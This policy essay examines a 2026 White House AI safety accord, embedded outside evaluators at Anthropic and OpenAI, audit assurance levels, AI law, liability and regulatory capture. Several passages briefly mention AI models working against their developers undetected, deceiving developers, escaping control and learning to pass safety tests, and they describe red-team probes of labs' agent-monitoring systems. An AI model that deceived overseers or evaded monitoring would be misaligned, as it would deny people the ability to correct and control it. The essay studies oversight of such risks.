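The accord's wording is weak, as a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place, and government lawyers strike out such words because nobody can prove that a company has broken them. By the official's reading, the only thing the companies "will" do is hold meetings.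 This slightly overstates the case, since the signatories also wrote near the end that each of their companies is committed to the controls and audits, though they didn't specify what would count as having them.

The board committee's members are meant to be independent of management, but directors normally still answer to shareholders. Even an honest, well-informed committee that looked after shareholders would reject the $100 million safety measure in the earlier example, because it saved the lab only $50 million. Anthropic and OpenAI have directors who may, at least on paper, decide otherwise, while Google, Meta and Nvidia are ordinary companies without such an arrangement.

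INPO had solved several of these problems by the 1990s.

| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | An auditor the company chooses |
| Who sees the result | The trade association | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | The company's board |
| Cost of a bad result | None from the association | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and possible closure | None in the text |

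The accord is better than Responsible Care was at the start because it includes at least some outside review. INPO's example suggests that publication may not be essential, since INPO keeps its reports confidential. But its results reach people who can act on them and who would lose money if they didn't.

### The critics and the Cato Institute

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" on the day of the signing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a more specific criticism in a Brookings Institution commentary, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). He argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made the general point that "Power does not regulate itself" in *The empty national AI policy framework*, about an earlier White House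 plan. Google, Amazon and Meta all donate to Brookings, so this criticism runs against the interests of some of its funders.

Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough. The administration followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic and other firms, thinks it is even clearer now that the government has to act. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

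The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a more favourable view. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. He likes that it is flexible and lets labs choose auditors without the state having to license those auditors first. These points have some merit, since a rule written in early 2026 about how to contain AI agents might have been out of date by July, and labs could release several generations of models before a licensing scheme was set up. David Sacks argued that the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

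A pledge can be adopted quickly, which is a good reason to start with one but not a reason to oppose adding a penalty. Labs can also stay flexible without secrecy, since a lab could change its controls every week and still publish its auditor's opinion of them.

Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also points out that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies keep the commitments, or what would count as failing. Companies may still feel less free to ignore the accord than its text implies. Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said that the administration would probably again impose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate", and the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

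But a vague threat does little to make a promise credible. If officials can punish a company for anything they call a failure to cooperate, its best protection is to stay on good terms with them, which doesn't require containing its models. The $60 million forfeit in the earlier example worked only because the lab would keep the money if it bought the safety measure. A penalty that depends on politics could fall on a careful lab and spare a careless one. Anthropic had already faced something similar when the Pentagon sanctioned it over its usage rules.

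Wheeler and Cato object to the same gaps in the accord. Wheeler expects the companies to fill them to suit themselves, and Cato fears that the White House will fill them arbitrarily. The record of the earlier pledges supports Wheeler more. Most companies that made pledges at Seoul produced the document they had promised, whose existence anyone could check, but left out the stopping points, which they could define as they liked. Cato's fear is also reasonable, but a statute with clear duties and limits would address it better than a looser pledge would.

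Dario Amodei told reporters at the White House that the accord was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg used the same words.

### What the signatories have done since

OpenAI and Anthropic have involved outsiders more than the accord requires, though not always because of it. Anthropic let METR publish its findings about the company. OpenAI had brought in METR over the Hugging Face incident well before the signing, and said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Little can be inferred from either company's example about Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

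The accord itself had no timetable for its first nine weeks. On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

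Setting deadlines is real progress, because outsiders can now check whether a company has met them. Stan (2026) reported the dates on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so journalists know when to ask companies whether they have complied. It is also easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm.

Oddly, however, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help to write those standards, which might improve them, but it would then be auditing against standards it had helped to write. The companies might also learn during that month which standards they can easily meet. If each company writes its own, there could be six different minimums, and an investor or regulator could not compare one company's clean audit with another's.

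The December statement still included no penalty for missing a date. Of the six, xAI has the least reassuring record with such deadlines. It delivered its final Seoul framework more than three months after its own deadline.

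## Outside evaluators, law and liability as checks on a lab's word

The six signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Auditors make a broken promise more likely to be noticed, but this deters a lab only if it then faces a penalty, such as losing customers or staff. In the earlier example, where a lab gains $50 million by breaking its promise, the penalty has to exceed about $167 million if outsiders catch 30 percent of breaches, but only about $56 million if they catch 90 percent.

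### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the lab trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other labs.

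Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outside evaluators are supposed to study that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have the right expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it. It began this arrangement with METR in October.

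Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material.

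Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval before it publishes. Days before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open.

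Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, and no law requires it to keep METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

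OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could work against their developers undetected. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

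Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from office rumours, but an employee may know about a problem that left no documents behind. If OpenAI refused to confirm that problem, readers would learn only that it had refused to confirm some unspecified claim.

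### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's most important findings about Anthropic came from an earlier, separate arrangement, under which it examined internal records and interviewed about 15 staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic using its own AI for research.

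The estimate is rough, and METR's team was not unanimous. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, collects the figures.

| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
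| Staff's own guesses about how much faster they work | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. It could still be consistent with the other figures. If the work that AI speeds up took 55 percent of the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for training runs and other delays took the rest, doing that work 12 times faster would double the overall pace.

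METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two, but in the private version it was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

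At 1.97 times the old pace, two years of progress takes about 12.2 months. By that indicator, Anthropic fell short of the threshold in its own policy by less than a week. Its public statement was literally true but left out what readers most needed to know. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, so their disagreement was more about how the company described its progress than about how dangerous those models were.

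### What the access achieved and what the redactions cost

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR's data included three internal models better than anything the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed.

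METR has also criticised a company that gave it access. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and faulted Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Other visits produced findings that a lab could act on directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October found more weaknesses.

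But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the full report, which is about 100 pages long. METR could mark where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A reader who doubts METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

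Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted this drawback in a reply that ETV Bharat published in full. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could also show other labs how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The second reason is sound, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could endanger everybody. But a company that cared only about its lead would redact the same pages, so the redactions are no evidence about Anthropic's motives. A government agency or a second evaluator could check the complete report without competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it.

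The number of redactions is also a poor guide to how free an evaluator was. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but Anthropic had the right to veto it. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, so they had fewer secrets to redact.

Delay weakens outside review further. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months, and it was already using newer models for its research.

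Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned in September that talk of auditing was getting ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argues that labs don't yet make structured claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may have taught it to pass the tests. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements, but an evaluator who judges a model safe is giving an opinion, which other experts can't properly dispute without seeing what it is based on.

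### Are embedded evaluators like bank supervisors?

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that these supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines.

American bank examiners have powers that METR lacks. If METR thought Anthropic was developing AI too fast, it could publish that opinion but couldn't make Anthropic slow down. A bank must let its examiners see its records, and obstructing them is a crime. The bank can't replace them with examiners it prefers. Their agencies can fine the bank, remove its managers and restrict its business. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond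 its size at the end of 2017, and kept the limit in place until 2025.

Having these powers doesn't ensure that supervisors use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors didn't know, because examiners keep their ratings confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its views. Five days after METR's November reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Fear of shareholder lawsuits may have influenced that disclosure more than METR did. But outside reviews also strengthen that fear, because a company takes a bigger legal risk by playing down something a reviewer has just published.

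Karpf also doubts that evaluators will stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects poorly paid evaluators at neighbouring desks to apply for them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, unlike Enron, which paid its auditor, Andersen. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay 35 people $400,000 a year for five years. But access can influence an evaluator much as fees do, because a research group that studies frontier models has a lot to lose if a lab shuts it out. The comparison with Andersen may better fit Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because it also has a business helping clients use Claude.

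Personal ties are also a problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Most of the people able to evaluate a frontier model know one another, so strict independence rules could leave very few evaluators.

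Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that large banks get teams of resident examiners, while six people at a frontier lab will spend much of their time just keeping up with its documents. He proposes adding evaluators as the models become more capable.

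Judging by the record so far, Karpf is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but his claim that monitoring without state power doesn't work is too strong. METR's monitoring uncovered a misleading statement and flaws in both labs' monitoring systems. It is much less certain that METR could do the same at a lab that wanted to hide something.

### Levels of assurance

That difference is central to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published in January 2026 by a group led by Miles Brundage, who once ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit can be trusted. They range from a time-limited look at particular systems to continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception.

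Suppose one of a lab's 100 internal incident reports is damning, and an auditor has time to read 20. If the lab picks the 20, the auditor will probably never see the damning one. If the auditor picks them at random, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it. An auditor who reads all 100 will find it unless the lab has deleted it. To guard against deletion, the auditor needs continuous records that the lab can't alter.

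Level 1 is close to the outside testing that leading labs already commission. A good result means the auditors found no serious problem in what they saw, but much of what they saw came from the lab. At level 2, auditors have deeper access to confidential information and look more at how the company works, so an outsider can put more trust in its general practices. At level 3, they rely even less on the company's own statements. Only at level 4 could an outsider conclude that the company isn't hiding something important, which would be strong enough assurance to support a treaty between rival countries. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

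For its November assessment, METR had better access than in a typical level 1 audit, but far less than in a level 4 audit. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR had admitted that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

The accord's auditors could be working at any of these levels. A lab that hires one for a two-week level 1 audit and a lab that accepts permanent monitoring can both say they have an independent auditor.

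### What the law requires

Governments have started to require some of what labs used to promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature rewrote to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most powerful models, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine these makers since August 2026. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act under a much older law that bans deceptive and unfair business practices.

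| Law | What a lab must disclose | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | To the public, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; to the state, serious incidents and summaries of the risks of internal use | The attorney general can sue, but nobody has to audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar documents, and incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
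| EU AI Act | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents, mostly to regulators | The AI Office, which can test models itself | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| FTC Act | Nothing in advance | FTC investigators | Usually an order first; about $53,000 for each violation of that order |

A single SB 53 fine is 2 percent of the $50 million that the lab in the example gains by breaking its word, so even certain detection wouldn't deter the lab unless California could prove more than 50 violations. The EU, however, could fine a company with a turnover of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion, and a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter that company from breaking its word for the same gain.

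SB 53 adds two useful checks to a voluntary framework. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it inside the company.

But its definition of an incident is narrow. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, so a lab could argue that it didn't have to report most of them. A company can also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, which are much the same grounds that Anthropic gave METR.

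The EU goes further on checking. The AI Office can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it from the market. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a recognised way to comply. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed or the company can't find qualified ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show regulators in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

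However, the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a lab uses only for its own research may largely fall outside them. METR's findings suggest that this gap is becoming serious, because labs were already using such models to help build their successors.

Amodei wants American law to close some of these gaps. The legislation he outlined in November would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. It would also slow frontier development and stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress required embedded evaluators and a public body appointed them, much of Karpf's objection would no longer apply.

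### Lying about a promise and withdrawing it

The FTC usually treats a company's claim as deceptive if it would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This test works well against a chatbot company that falsely advertises parental alerts. Consumer law is weaker when a promise was meant to protect people other than customers, as with OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its superalignment team. Somebody choosing a chatbot for help with homework probably didn't care how much computing power that team got.

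The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. Unfairness would be a more natural basis than deception for its reported 2026 investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, since Hugging Face was not harmed by relying on a false advertisement. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for the damage their products do.

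The Federal Trade Commission's first case against a company for false claims often ends in an order without a fine, but breaking the order can be expensive. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order, far more than it would have paid for the original false claims.

These laws generally don't stop a lab from openly withdrawing a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, a large developer that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could have faced legal action if it had secretly ignored its promise to pause. Because it announced the change, the law offers little remedy to anyone who relied on the old version. The EU can enforce its own minimum requirements whatever a company's policy says, but the American rules mostly hold a lab to what it currently says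 it is doing.

### How far liability and insurance go

Liability can cover harms that no lawmaker foresaw, if victims can prove their case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make that easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence or have bought the product. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, would have had to sue under another law.

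Better courts can't make a company pay for damage that exceeds its assets, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it. In the earlier example, a $100 million measure cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, and the lab has only $5 billion to lose. Suppose the law also required the lab to carry $10 billion of insurance. The measure would then save the lab $50 million in its own expected losses and up to $100 million in premiums. With the full premium saving, the lab would save more than the measure costs, so it would buy it.

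This works only if the insurer can tell whether the lab has taken the measure. If the insurer charges careful and careless labs the same premium, the $100 million saving disappears and the lab skips the measure again. Insurers would therefore need auditors at least as much as the public does. They also lack data, because there have been too few AI catastrophes to price the risk.

The insurance labs have bought is far too small for this purpose. With OpenAI's reported $300 million of coverage, the same measure would save about $3 million in premiums. The nuclear industry's solution, in which every reactor owner contributes after a large accident, could raise more money and would give careful labs a reason to inspect careless ones. If five labs each had to contribute up to $10 billion, the pool would just cover the $50 billion accident, but only half a percent of the cost of a $10 trillion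 pandemic.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes making labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could have been a vast one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. For an accident that did $10 million of damage and had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $500 billion, the court would add $500 million. If the chance was one in 10,000, it should add only $50 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would keep them below $100 million here. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and it can't work for a catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller accident.

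For ordinary accidents, then, liability can close most of the gap between a lab's losses and society's. For accidents that cause tens of billions in damage, it could close part of the gap if insurance were compulsory and insurers could see what happens inside the labs. For larger accidents, only a rule that applies before the accident can do much to close the gap.

### Do labs want rules in order to shut out rivals?

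In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one powerful company in it, bends regulation to serve its own interests. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that Sacks was wrong about the motive and that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that the staff were genuinely worried but called the company's mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from framing safety as a problem while building the technology.

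Karpf also thinks Amodei is sincere, but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. They would have the government require every company to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. A fixed cost does hurt small companies more. A $20 million audit is less than 0.1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but 20 percent of a year's revenue for a firm that takes in $100 million. SB 53's revenue threshold partly addresses this complaint, because companies below $500 million escape the heaviest duties, and one at that line would spend 4 percent of its revenue on the same audit.

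The racing models explain why a company could honestly want rules for everyone. In the two-lab example where each lab loses 50 in a catastrophe, a rule that makes both careful raises each lab's payoff from 25 to 45. The same rule makes the world safer, so profiting from it doesn't prove bad faith. Rivals that privately agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

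We would expect a lab to ask for rules whether it was greedy or sincerely concerned, so the request doesn't reveal its motive, but the details of the rules can. Suppose two labs each produce a new generation of models every four months, and the leader is one generation ahead. A speed limit of one generation a year turns its four-month lead into a twelve-month lead. A ceiling that stops everybody at the same level until outsiders confirm that it is safe to continue lets the rival catch up within four months. A leader that supports the speed limit may therefore be protecting its position, while one that supports the ceiling is giving up its lead.

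Other choices would be informative for the same reason. A lab that mainly feared catastrophe should be willing to let a public body choose its evaluators and read the pages the lab hides from competitors. It should also accept exemptions for small firms that pose little danger, which a lab that mainly wanted protection from competitors would resist. The latter would also prefer rules it has already paid to comply with.

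Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024, when it was a smaller challenger, it asked California to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, so that the state could not punish labs before any harm had occurred. It later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025, and by late 2026 it was asking for speed limits. Its concern may have grown with the danger, as Amodei says. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is now winning the race, so a speed limit would suit it best now. If a rival overtook Anthropic and it still asked for the same limits, the charge of regulatory capture would be much harder to believe.
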